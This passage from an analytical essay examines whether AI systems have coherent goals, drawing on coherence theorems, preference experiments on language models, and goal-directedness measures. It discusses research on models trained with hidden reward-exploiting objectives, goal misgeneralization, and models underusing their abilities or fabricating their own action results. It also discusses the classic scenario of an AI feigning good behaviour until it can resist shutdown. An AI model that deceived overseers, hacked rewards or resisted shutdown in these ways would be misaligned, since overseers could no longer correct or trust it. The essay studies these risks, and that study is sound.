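The dispute about the title matters little, because Thornley doesn't deny that the theorems are true. The challenge is more interesting, but it doesn't look impossible to meet. An AI could manage a couple's belongings and prefer one arrangement to another only when both of them do. If the husband wants the egg, the wife wants the album and neither would change their mind for a dollar, the AI has a preferential gap. It never loses anything by leaving things as they are. Many organizations that need several people's consent work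 in a similar way. It's harder to say whether a superhuman system would keep such gaps, and one coherent example doesn't show how likely that is.

A more technical objection targets the transitivity that Thornley's policy depends on. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. It concludes that if a plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences obeys this principle, it will violate transitivity and so allow money pumps.

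A puzzle about two boxes shows the difficulty. Someone flips a coin to decide which box gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. You can't see inside. However the coin landed, you have no preference between the boxes' contents, because adding a dollar to the egg or the album isn't enough to make you prefer it to the other. The right box therefore never does worse, so by the principle you shouldn't prefer the left. Yet each box has an even chance of holding the egg or the album, and the left also has a dollar. The left box is better than it would be without the dollar, and without the dollar it seems exactly as good as the right. If so, transitivity requires you to prefer the left.

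An agent can avoid this by giving up the principle and comparing options only by their overall chances. It would then take the left box. So the objection limits how an agent with gaps can make decisions, but doesn't show that the agent has to close them.

Defenders of utility maximization can also reply that the policy restricts the agent more over time, because each time the agent turns something down, it rules out everything worse. If it keeps the album instead of taking the egg with a dollar, it can never accept the egg alone, and if it later refuses the egg with $100, it can't accept the egg with $50. After enough refusals, it might behave much like an agent that put a definite price on the album. How closely it approaches a utility maximizer would depend on which offers it gets and in what order.

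### Will an AI avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because advanced AI will avoid exploitation and an agent can only avoid exploitation by acting that way. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks people can learn something about how to model advanced systems from the way it fails.

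Thornley's policy undermines the step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing utility. The prediction that AI will avoid exploitation also has a weakness, because an agent can be vulnerable to a money pump without ever encountering one. A trader would have to discover the agent's circular preferences, own the right goods and make the right offers in the right order. Repairing preferences also takes resources, as Omohundro allowed, and it isn't worth spending a thousand dollars of computing time to fix a flaw that loses three dollars a year.

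Pessimists can reply that a powerful AI will face clever opponents who look for such flaws, perhaps including other AI systems that can find them easily. This is a fair point, but it means that the pressure to repair flaws depends on the AI's environment and applies only to flaws that opponents can find and profit from.

Even a system that tries to repair its inconsistent preferences may not become the kind of agent the argument needs. In Grace's fruit example, after the entity's first failed repair, it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but likes bananas exactly as much as pears. If it then decides to value pears and apples equally, its preferences are still circular because it still prefers apples to bananas. It can remove this last inconsistency by valuing apples and bananas equally too, but then it has no preference among the three fruits.

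At that point the entity is coherent and doesn't care which fruit it gets. One different repair at the start, preferring apples to pears, would have left it with a sensible ranking. So knowing that an entity will become coherent doesn't tell us what it will want afterward, or whether it will want anything strongly.

### Testing the preferences of language models

Experiments on language models avoid some of these difficulties because researchers choose the list of outcomes in advance. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), many of them at the Center for AI Safety, ran the best-known tests in *Utility Engineering*. They showed models two short descriptions of states of the world and asked them to choose the one they preferred. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, since models often favor whichever comes first. Then they looked for a set of utilities, with some random variation,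 that would predict the answers.

The more capable a model was, the better a utility function fitted its choices. The researchers also measured how often a model's preferences among three outcomes ran in a circle. In the most capable models, the probability was below 1 percent. Random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circles. The larger models also tended to value a gamble close to the average of its outcomes' utilities, as the theorem requires. When they answered open questions instead of picking between two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

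Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it wouldn't normally say so if asked directly.

These results answer Shah's objection for this limited set of outcomes, since the models could have given circular answers, and the smaller ones did so more often. The results are also evidence against the view that language models have no stable preferences at all.

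Forced choices between the egg and the album can't test completeness in Thornley's sense, however, because a model will split its answers whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Telling the two apart would take something like his dollar test. Suppose a model chose the egg with $100 over the egg alone 98 times in 100, but split evenly between the album and either version of the egg. If each item had one fixed score, with the same random variation for all of them, the model should also have chosen the egg with $100 over the album 98 times in 100, so the even split would be evidence of a gap.

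Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a different doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested whether leading language models hold stable views on questions that researchers use to compare cultures. The models' answers varied a great deal with the format of the question, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others. Asking models to adopt a culture's perspective also had erratic effects. Khan and colleagues concluded that small changes in method could strongly change the result of such an evaluation.

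They mostly studied cultural attitudes, so their results don't refute the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found. But the results do show why a good fit under one wording isn't enough. If a model ranks outcomes consistently within each of two formats but differently between them, each set of answers could pass the test for circles while the combined set fails it. The model would then have a separate utility function for each format, but the theorem requires a single one for all questions. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, which removes only one effect of this sort.

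Both sets of experiments also rely mainly on what models answer. A model that picks an option in a questionnaire gives up nothing to get it, whereas the agent in the money pump pays a dollar each time. A more direct test of the classic premise would give an AI agent a budget, tools and several tasks that compete for both, and check whether the utilities fitted to its answers predict what it spends. The predictions would have to hold when the wording changes and when a rule the agent follows gets in the way.

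## Is a goal a pattern in behavior or something represented inside a system?

A utility function that fits a model's answers, like the ones Mazeika and colleagues found, summarizes how the model chooses, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the model represents the outcomes it seems to prefer. The claim that an AI system has a goal is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the goal explains and predicts what the system does, whatever happens inside it (a *behavioral goal*), or that the system encodes some outcome and uses that encoding to choose its actions (an *internally represented goal*).

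### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defense of the behavioral sense. He pointed out that people predict things in several ways. They use physics to predict where a falling stone will land. They can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its design, without knowing anything about its circuits. They can also treat something as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It lets someone who has never read a chess program's code predict that the program will take an undefended queen. In Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts.

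Garfinkel discussed a thermostat and a chess program. Saying that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a house warm tells people little that they don't already know from "a switch closes when it gets cold". Saying that a chess program has a goal is much more informative, because nobody can follow the millions of positions it examines. On this view, having a goal is a matter of degree and, as under Yudkowsky's rule about short descriptions, depends partly on what the observer knows.

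Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* centers on a behavioral definition of wanting. He says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

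Soares wrote the essay to answer people who were reassured that language models didn't seem to want much. Language models were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and he thought the lack of wanting and the poor performance were more or less the same fact. No plan for a long project survives unchanged, so a system that finishes such a project must keep returning to its target after each surprise, and this is what he means by wanting. He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one people trained the system to pursue. If its makers try to shut the system down, they become another obstacle to reaching its target.

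Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that when they say an AI wants something, they mean it will behave as though it does, reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether such an AI would have feelings like ours.

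Another part of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, describes several steps toward such behavior. A rock rolling downhill doesn't show it, but would if it kept changing course to avoid ravines. A thermostat shows a little, because it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in many kinds of weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever without detecting the fault.

Some animals do only slightly better. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, then comes out for the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver goes further, treating a leak in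 its dam as something to stop by whatever means work.

In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist reviewing the book had no doubt that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questioned the earlier step of reasoning about an AI as though it had agency and preferences. Dennett would answer that "as though" is enough when the predictions succeed. But they have succeeded only in situations people have observed, and nobody has observed the situation in the classic argument, where an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with its makers.

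### An outcome encoded inside

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first released in 2022, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann treated goals as something represented inside a system. They argued that capable networks will probably learn to represent outcomes internally and choose actions by predicting which ones will lead to those outcomes. They worried most about *broadly scoped* goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unfamiliar situations.

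A thermostat has no goal in this sense, because its bent metal strip responds to the current temperature and nothing in it predicts future temperatures. Leela, the chess network, is a partial case. It represents future moves and often uses them, but in the forgotten puzzles it found the winning line and played something else.

A clearer example is a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues identified eleven channels, which are groups of numbers inside the network, that track the location of the cheese. By changing these numbers, they could partly control where the mouse went. The network therefore encoded a target and used that encoding to choose actions. However, the encoding was redundant and spread across the network, which pursued different goals in different contexts.

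### Why the same training record supports different forecasts

In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who memorizes turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, with a driver who has learned the street map. The difference is like that between Grace's reflex machine and a planner, and it doesn't show in the drivers' behavior until a road is closed.

Even if a system has a map, its past behavior may not show whether it also represents a destination, or which one. Suppose two drivers both know the streets, and one is going to an office while the other is going to the café next door. They take the same route until the café moves, so their earlier trips don't show which driver was going where.

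Training faces the same limitation, because, as Redwood Research argued, systems with very different motives can all score highly in it.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun demonstrated the problem. In the game, a character runs and jumps from left to right, avoiding hazards, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

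"It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the training behavior equally well, and their predictions differed only when the researchers moved the coin. When they moved it in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often.

The experiment doesn't show that the agent had an internally represented goal of reaching the end. A set of reflexes for running right and jumping over things would have produced much the same failure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look inside the agent or test it on stranger levels, for example ones where the only way to the end starts by going left.

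Language models make it harder to find a test that distinguishes one goal from another. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model an objective that its ordinary behavior didn't reveal. They first taught it about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws.

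The model also began to exploit flaws that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is better evidence of an objective than any single habit would be, because we would expect it if the model was trying to please reward models but not if it had only learned separate habits.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internals, testing its behavior and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, failed.

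Behavioral evidence can still reveal a good deal if the tests are varied enough. *AuditBench* (2026), a later study by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, used 56 models with planted behaviors of 14 kinds, such as secretly favoring a particular country, which the models didn't admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that sent the models many varied prompts, and tools for looking inside the models helped less. In both studies, however, the planted objective showed up in behavior that investigators could provoke. Neither study shows that investigators could find an objective that a capable system would not act on until it could no longer be stopped.

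### Does an AI want what somebody asked it for?

Critics of Soares's essay objected that it changed the meaning of "want". Suppose someone asks a language model how to win a local election and reports each setback as it happens. The model suggests good ways around every obstacle, so the user and model together keep returning to the target, and in the behaviorist sense that combined system wants to win. But if the user then asks how to lose the election gracefully, the model will help just as readily. The classic argument depends on an aim that people can't change by typing a different request.

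Defenders of Soares replied that a machine good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals of its own, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. This may be true, but it is a separate prediction about what training produces, and the machine's success at long tasks doesn't establish it.

Another reply is that the relevant system includes more than the model. A program might prompt the model for the next step, carry it out, return the result and repeat this a thousand times. The model may have no lasting aim, but the combination does, and it could do harm. I would test the combination the same way as the model alone, by asking whether a person could change its aim or stop the loop. If the program obeys a stop command, the combination pursues its aim only until someone gives that command.

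A chess program shows that wanting can be strong but narrow. Soares counts chess programs as showing some wanting, because they steer the board toward checkmate however their opponents move. But an ordinary chess program does nothing if its opponent knocks the board over or unplugs the computer, because it overcomes only obstacles that take the form of chess moves. Omohundro's chess robot has a wider scope, since its calculations include its owner and the plug.

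If a goal is a pattern in behavior, a claim that a system "wants" something is incomplete unless it specifies both a target and the range of obstacles the system would overcome to reach it. Soares wrote that a long-horizon system must handle whatever surprises the world produces, which is a reason to expect a wide range. But a system could get around broken software, late deliveries and bad weather and still stop when its supervisor tells it to.

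### Three attempts at precision

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg tried to turn the behavioral sense of a goal into something people can calculate. They compared two ways of describing a system. Describing it as a device means specifying how it will respond to each input. Describing it as an agent means giving it a goal and predicting that it will mostly act to achieve that goal. They calculate how probable each kind of description is, given what the system has done.

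Suppose the device descriptions together gave the observed behavior a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agent descriptions gave it 1 in 10. An observer who began with even odds should then think the system is 100 times as likely to be an agent as a device, which is a probability of about 99 percent that it is an agent. Simpler goals start with higher probabilities, so an observer gains little by inventing a complicated goal to match everything the system did. This partly answers Shah's objection that any behavior fits some utility function.

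In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, which can be tested by intervention. For example, suppose someone swaps a thermostat's wires so that the signal for heat turns on the air conditioning. The thermostat keeps sending the same signal as the house gets colder, so it fails the test. An engineer who knew about the swap would have built the thermostat differently, so the engineer passes, and so does a system made up of the engineer and the thermostat.

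A trained network raises the same question about where the system ends. It adapts if engineers retrain it after the change. Otherwise, it adapts only if it can detect the change and adjust while running, as a programming agent does when a command stops working and it tries another. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and a person has to decide in advance which parts of the situation count as ordinary events and which count as the rules that govern them.

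In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. Following Dennett, they base the score on how much better someone can predict the system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or its right. It sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they assume that the mouse behaves as randomly as it can while still succeeding that often, which avoids adding assumptions about how it thinks. They then use whichever level predicts the real mouse best:

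score = average log₂(probability the goal model gave the actual choice) − log₂(probability of that choice at random)

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.9 to moving toward the cheese and 0.1 to moving away. The base-2 logarithms are about −0.15 and −3.32, so their average is 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−3.32), or about −0.47. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −1. The score is −0.47 − (−1), or about 0.53 bits.

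| How often the mouse moves toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

The last row looks odd, but a mouse that avoids cheese nine times in ten isn't behaving randomly toward cheese either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this result could give such a mouse a negative score.

The measure also distinguishes pursuing a goal from behaving predictably. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Assuming that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than guessing, so the mouse scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, and doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

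The score adds up over decisions, so a mouse that makes ten separate choices, each correct 90 percent of the time, scores about 5.3 bits, more than a mouse that makes a single choice perfectly. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a goal. It doesn't measure how much the system would sacrifice to reach the goal, which the classic argument also depends on.

When researchers don't know a system's goal, they can search for the one that best predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the intended goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so "reach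 the nearest squares" predicted its behavior better than the intended goal did.

They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. Evidence of a long-term goal therefore turns up early, but behavior tomorrow may not reveal whether tomorrow's state is what the system ultimately wants or only a means. Bostrom's argument depends on this difference, because an agent drops a means once it stops being useful.

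Like the earlier attempts to measure optimization, the score depends on the observer's choices. The mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score if the observer asks whether it has goals concerning its own movements, because the goal of going left fits its behavior perfectly. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. If the observer leaves out what the system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

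The score also applies only to the situations tested. The CoinRun agent would have scored well for pursuing the coin throughout training. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference sends them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside networks might eventually help with both problems, though they consider behavioral methods more practical for now.

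### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better measurement will settle the matter. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behavior or from its internals. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends as much on the model as on the system.

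Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections change the mouse example. If the grid has no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as the best possible search for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good at reaching the black hole. I don't think these cases weaken the measure much. It gives a mouse with no cheese a score of 0, which Rajcic and Søgaard point out is also the highest score available there. But MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there isn't one. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think these technical problems are easy to fix. They mention a 2025 method, which other researchers have applied to language models, that estimates a model's abilities and then checks whether the model uses them.

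Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or be content to claim it and eat it later. These descriptions include different conditions, and a few trips across a grid aren't enough to show which is correct.

A pessimist can answer that the details often don't matter. To predict whether a machine will resist being unplugged, we don't need to know whether it wants mozzarella or cheddar, because being unplugged would prevent it from getting either, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. But some details matter a great deal. A machine with the goal "get the cheese" and one with the goal "get the cheese unless someone tells you to stop" could behave identically until someone told them to stop, and only then would the difference affect whether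 people could control them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. A defender of these measures can reply that a quantity may exist even if nobody can calculate it exactly, and that people often judge a poker player's aims without solving poker. Still, the objection makes these measures less useful for assessing AI risk, since the worrying cases all involve an AI and people who respond to each other.

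Rajcic and Søgaard then turn to methods that look for goals inside a system. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse that only registers "something yellow" may still be searching for cheese, if the yellow thing around is cheese. To test the method, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify, from a network's raw weights (the numbers adjusted in training), which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

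This experiment is weak evidence against internal goals. The networks only sorted points into two groups, with no outcome to bring about and no plan to make, so they may have had no goal to find. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that their classifier might have caused the failure, though they think it has a deeper cause. The maze researchers succeeded by studying one network's activity while it moved through mazes and then changing that activity. The change sent the mouse somewhere else, so their finding can't be dismissed as just a way of describing the network.

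The philosophical point still holds in a weaker form, because someone has to interpret the eleven channels as standing for cheese, and in another setting they might stand for anything yellow. But different interpretations predict different behavior in new mazes, and some of those predictions will be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures could still be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions.

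They would prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations, looking at how persistent the systems are, how they respond to rules and how they affect what happens, without first deciding what their goals are. They admit that people may later use AI in ways that no present simulation covers. A further difficulty is that, if the classic argument is right, a dangerous system would behave well in any simulation it recognized.

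### Which sense does each step need?

The first steps of the classic argument, about how capable the machine becomes, don't use the word "goal". The later steps don't all need the same sense of it:

| Step | What the step needs |
|---|---|
| The machine has a goal | A behavioral goal is enough |
| The goal is not what people want | A goal that predicts behavior outside training, where it can come apart from the intended one |
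| The machine behaves well until it is strong enough | An internally represented goal, since its behavior so far fits the goal people intended |
| It seizes resources and resists shutdown | An internal goal it plans with, or a behavioral goal whose range of obstacles includes people |
| People can't stop it | Only its behavior and abilities matter |

Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behavior, but they explain its spread by what happens inside the system. Much like Hubinger and colleagues, they argue that planning handles more kinds of situations than fixed reflexes do. In *The Road to Wanting*, they add that even a little planning helps, so natural selection can build it up gradually, and they expect AI training to do the same. If this is right, strong behavioral wanting is evidence of an internal goal, because planning is the easiest way to produce it.

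The strength of the evidence depends on the task and the training. The digger wasps show that purposeful-looking behavior can come from a script. The maze network shows that training can produce an encoded target, and CoinRun shows that the target, or whatever serves as one, can be wrong. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and predict that a mature AI will steer toward something that looks pointless and alien to us, with human extinction as a side effect. The experiments support the claim that what a system pursues can differ from what people intended, which is much weaker than the claim that it would be incompatible with people surviving.

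To avoid switching between senses of "goal", a pessimist could use the behavioral sense throughout and count human resistance among the obstacles a system with a goal overcomes. The step about resisting shutdown then follows almost by definition, but the first step becomes a much bolder claim, and evidence that AI systems finish long projects despite broken software no longer supports it. The pessimist could instead use the internal sense throughout, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann do. The first step then needs evidence from inside networks, which so far comes mostly from games and other small tasks.

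Even an internally represented goal doesn't guarantee that a system will resist shutdown. A reviewer of Soares's essay, who thought its main point was correct but obvious, noted that an AI might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity. If it wants integrity strongly enough, it will act with integrity when the two conflict, as many people do. The reviewer also thought that an AI might, in principle, have wants that never make betrayal look attractive, and that people could decline to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

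Soares's definition allows for an AI that keeps returning to its project after every setback except an instruction to stop. Its makers could test whether it makes this exception by telling it to stop while it is still too weak to refuse. But the test wouldn't distinguish an AI that wanted to act with integrity from one that understood the test and was waiting until it could refuse, because both would stop.

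## How goal-directed must an AI be before the arguments apply?

An AI that resumes its project after every setback but stops when ordered to is much more goal-directed than a thermostat and much less goal-directed than a utility maximizer. The classic writers mostly reasoned about machines close to a maximizer, but companies are building systems that fall well short of one. Whether the arguments apply to those systems depends on how much goal-directedness is enough for a disaster.

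### From thermostat to maximizer

Grace illustrates the range of goal-directedness by improving a thermostat in stages. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off. A better one uses a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and the next also controls the windows. Much further along, the system takes every well-priced chance to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing its owner's culture and building a mining empire.

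No physical machine could do enough computation to find the best action in every situation, so no real system is a perfect utility maximizer. Grace calls anything that pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximizer a *pseudo-agent*, which makes people pseudo-agents at best. This doesn't reassure her, because people may not be very close to utility maximizers, yet they already resemble them enough to be alarming.

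She sees more room for safety in *weak pseudo-agents*, which make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do. They don't search for new ways to bring the outcome about or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. Her reflex machine that tidies a house is one example. She also imagines an economy in which AI systems direct traffic, make films or try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system plans and forecasts, but it doesn't invent a technology for manipulating everyone's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behavior.

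Buyers have a reason to avoid systems close to a maximizer, but they will still pay for some initiative, since a system that plans for itself saves them work. Grace therefore expects demand to settle at a middle level of initiative, beyond which more would not be worth the side effects. She thinks this level is probably higher than is good for society, because some of the side effects will fall on people other than the buyers.

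Whether pressure toward goal-directedness leads to disaster depends heavily on two things nobody has measured, how strong the pressure is and how goal-directed a system must be before disaster becomes likely. As an invented example, suppose goal-directedness runs from 0 to 10 and today's systems are at 2. If the pressure adds half a point a year, systems will reach a dangerous level of 4 in four years, or a dangerous level of 9 in fourteen. If it adds one point in the first year and then half as much each year as the year before, systems will never reach 4. An argument that establishes only that the pressure exists is compatible with all three outcomes.

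One of Grace's scenarios already looks out of date. In 2022, she imagined that most demand might be for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. By 2025, when Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. The economic pressure to build goal-directed AI is therefore stronger than in her scenario, though this doesn't show how goal-directed an AI must be to be dangerous.

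### Several quantities under one name

Placing AIs on a single scale of goal-directedness may be misleading. Grace suspects that evaluating options consistently is fairly different from tending to modify oneself to become more coherent. The time horizon of an AI's goals also matters. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. Similarly, a perfect maximizer that cared only about the next five minutes would have little reason to take over anything.

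Richard Ngo had already divided agency into six traits in his 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles*. The last two columns of this table are rough illustrations, not Ngo's ratings:

| Trait | What a system high in it does | Ordinary chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None | High |
| Planning | Considers many courses of action, including long ones | High | Moderate |
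| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | High | Mixed |
| Scale | Takes account of effects far away and far in the future | One game | Varies |
| Coherence | Works as a whole toward the plan it judges best | High | Often low |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans when circumstances change | Only within the game | High |

Ngo treated each trait as a matter of degree. A chess program beats most people at planning and coherence, yet it is harmless because its plans don't include itself or anything beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot has the same skills plus self-awareness and scale, so its plans account for being unplugged, its owner and all the games it could still play. Evidence that AI systems are becoming better planners doesn't show that they are also gaining the robot's self-awareness and scale. The traits might rise together, since a system that runs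 a year-long project has to allow for its own limits and for distant effects, but that is a separate claim about what training produces.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern neural networks, and his colleagues divide agency into three "pillars". *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is its ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Goal-directedness* is its tendency to prefer one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. A person with locked-in syndrome, in their example, may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They claim that an AI needs all three pillars to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They propose to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable statements are but has no preferences about the world.

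This definition sets a very low standard for goal-directedness. On their account, a program that sorts items into classes has a preference if its designer artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. Most systems that meet this standard are harmless, so the degree of goal-directedness still matters. The claim that all three pillars are necessary settles only cases where at least one is absent.

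Suppose that danger behaved like the product of goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence, each scored from 0 to 10. A system that scored 4 on each would come to 64, and so would one that scored 1 on goal-directedness and 8 on the other two. Nobody has shown that danger works like this, but if it does, the level of goal-directedness at which systems become dangerous falls as they become more capable and people let them do more.

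Other researchers divide agency differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile each system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of giving it one score. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" and treat goal-directed behavior as one of five dimensions. Someone who reports that AI is becoming "more agentic" may mean only that people supervise it less.

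### How much of its ability does a model use?

The measures of goals that rely on prediction give a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − baseline score) ÷ (full-capability score − baseline score)

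The baseline is the score for acting at random. Suppose random actions score 2, a model using all its abilities would score 10, and the model actually scores 8. Its goal-directedness is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.75. A weaker model that scores 5, the most it could, gets (5 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2), or 1. It performs worse but is more goal-directed because it uses all its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues used tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with errors of about 10 percent. It could measure each block any number of times. In another, it had to divide the blocks between two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required building those towers, while the program sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or distracted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task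 combined the third with the unreliable measurements.

To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, run in March and April 2025. Most of the models didn't use their full abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, though they may have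 fallen slightly short on two of the tasks. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities reflects something stable about it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small parts of a task. If it underperforms there too, the method underestimates its ability and gives it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions, so their tests don't cover the kind of system that now does the longest tasks.

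A bigger limitation for the doom argument is that the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to be brief, in which case a model that skips measurements could be pursuing brevity effectively. Pessimists worry about this kind of unstated goal. Even a score of 1 would show only that the model used all its abilities on the blocks, not whether it would break a rule to do better.

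### Do errors become more random?

Many pessimists expect AI systems to pursue their goals more consistently as they become more capable. In a 2023 blog post, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, proposed that they become less consistent. He called this the "hot mess theory". According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he cited Grace's essay. He and others later tested the idea on language models, mostly through a research program at Anthropic.

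Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

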